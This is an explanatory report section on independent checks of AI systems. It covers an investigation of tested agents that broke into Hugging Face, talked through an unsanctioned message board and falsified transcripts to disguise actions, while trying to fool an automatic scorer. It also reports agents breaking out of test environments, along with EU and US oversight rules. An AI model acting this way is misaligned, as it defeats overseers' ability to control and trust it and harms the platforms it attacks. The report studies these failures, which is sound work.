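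### When investigators need AI to read the evidence

Also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

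The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read the transcripts.

They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The agents, which Wijk and colleagues call "often-unreliable", made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

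The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained small falsifications that agents had made while testing ways to disguise their actions.

The investigators used several checks:

- They read selected passages themselves and spot-checked the agents' conclusions.
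- They traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, to see how much of the activity their data covered.
- They compared their reconstructed times for agents' actions with 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- They merged two categories of message that the AI classifier could not reliably tell apart.

The second and third checks test whether the data were complete and in the right order, but not whether the AI summaries were accurate. To test accuracy, an investigator would need to check a random sample of summaries in full and calculate an error rate. This would be slow, because Wijk and colleagues found short passages difficult to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

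They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. Their method resembled recursive oversight, except that nobody had first shown that the AI assistants were reliable.

The investigation was also only partly independent. OpenAI set the range of dates, agreed to seven questions and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they say they knew their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They did point out gaps in the data in their first drafts, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back twice and expanding the original set of about 285 transcripts. Outside investigators can therefore improve the evidence even when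 the company controls access to it.

### Rules that require separate checkers

Governments have begun to require or encourage some of this separation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its outputs and stop it.

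The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces at a distance. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

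These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It will be some time before anyone can study their effects.

American rules on the subject are mostly voluntary. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that the people who build a model not be the ones who verify and validate it. It also suggests regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

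In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. The auditors will also need enough access to find problems the companies haven't noticed.

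There is little evidence that rules requiring human oversight improve decisions. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shifts blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who uses it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

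Green wrote about algorithms that advise officials, but his demand for evidence also applies to agents that act for themselves. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that current rules list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can do it at every decision.

His criticism applies less strongly to rules about permissions, because an inspector can verify that an agent has no access to its own logs, or that a named person can stop it. It is much harder to verify that someone thought carefully before approving an output. The two-person check falls between these cases. The law can require two separate confirmations, but if both people look at the same blurred photograph beside the same suggested name, they may well make the same mistake.

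### Incidents that never become public

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often oversight fails, because a company can disclose only what it finds and may not disclose all of that. Suppose one company has 100 serious incidents and detects 5% of them, while another has 20 and detects half. If both disclose everything they find, the first will report five incidents and the second, though safer, will report ten. Judging safety by the number of disclosures would penalise the company that looked harder for incidents.

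One company's disclosure can also lead another to look for similar incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic audited 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's first incident became public, and found cases of its own agents breaking out of test environments. The outlet adds that manual audits and outside researchers uncovered the two companies' known breakouts, while automated detection uncovered none. That record is worrying, but it leaves out any attempts that monitors stopped early, so it doesn't show that automated monitors are useless.

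Someone who reads the records of an AI system's work may find evidence of a fault. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents on research benchmarks. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate checker might have caught many of these errors. But the study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often the same checker would have raised a false alarm about a run that was going well.
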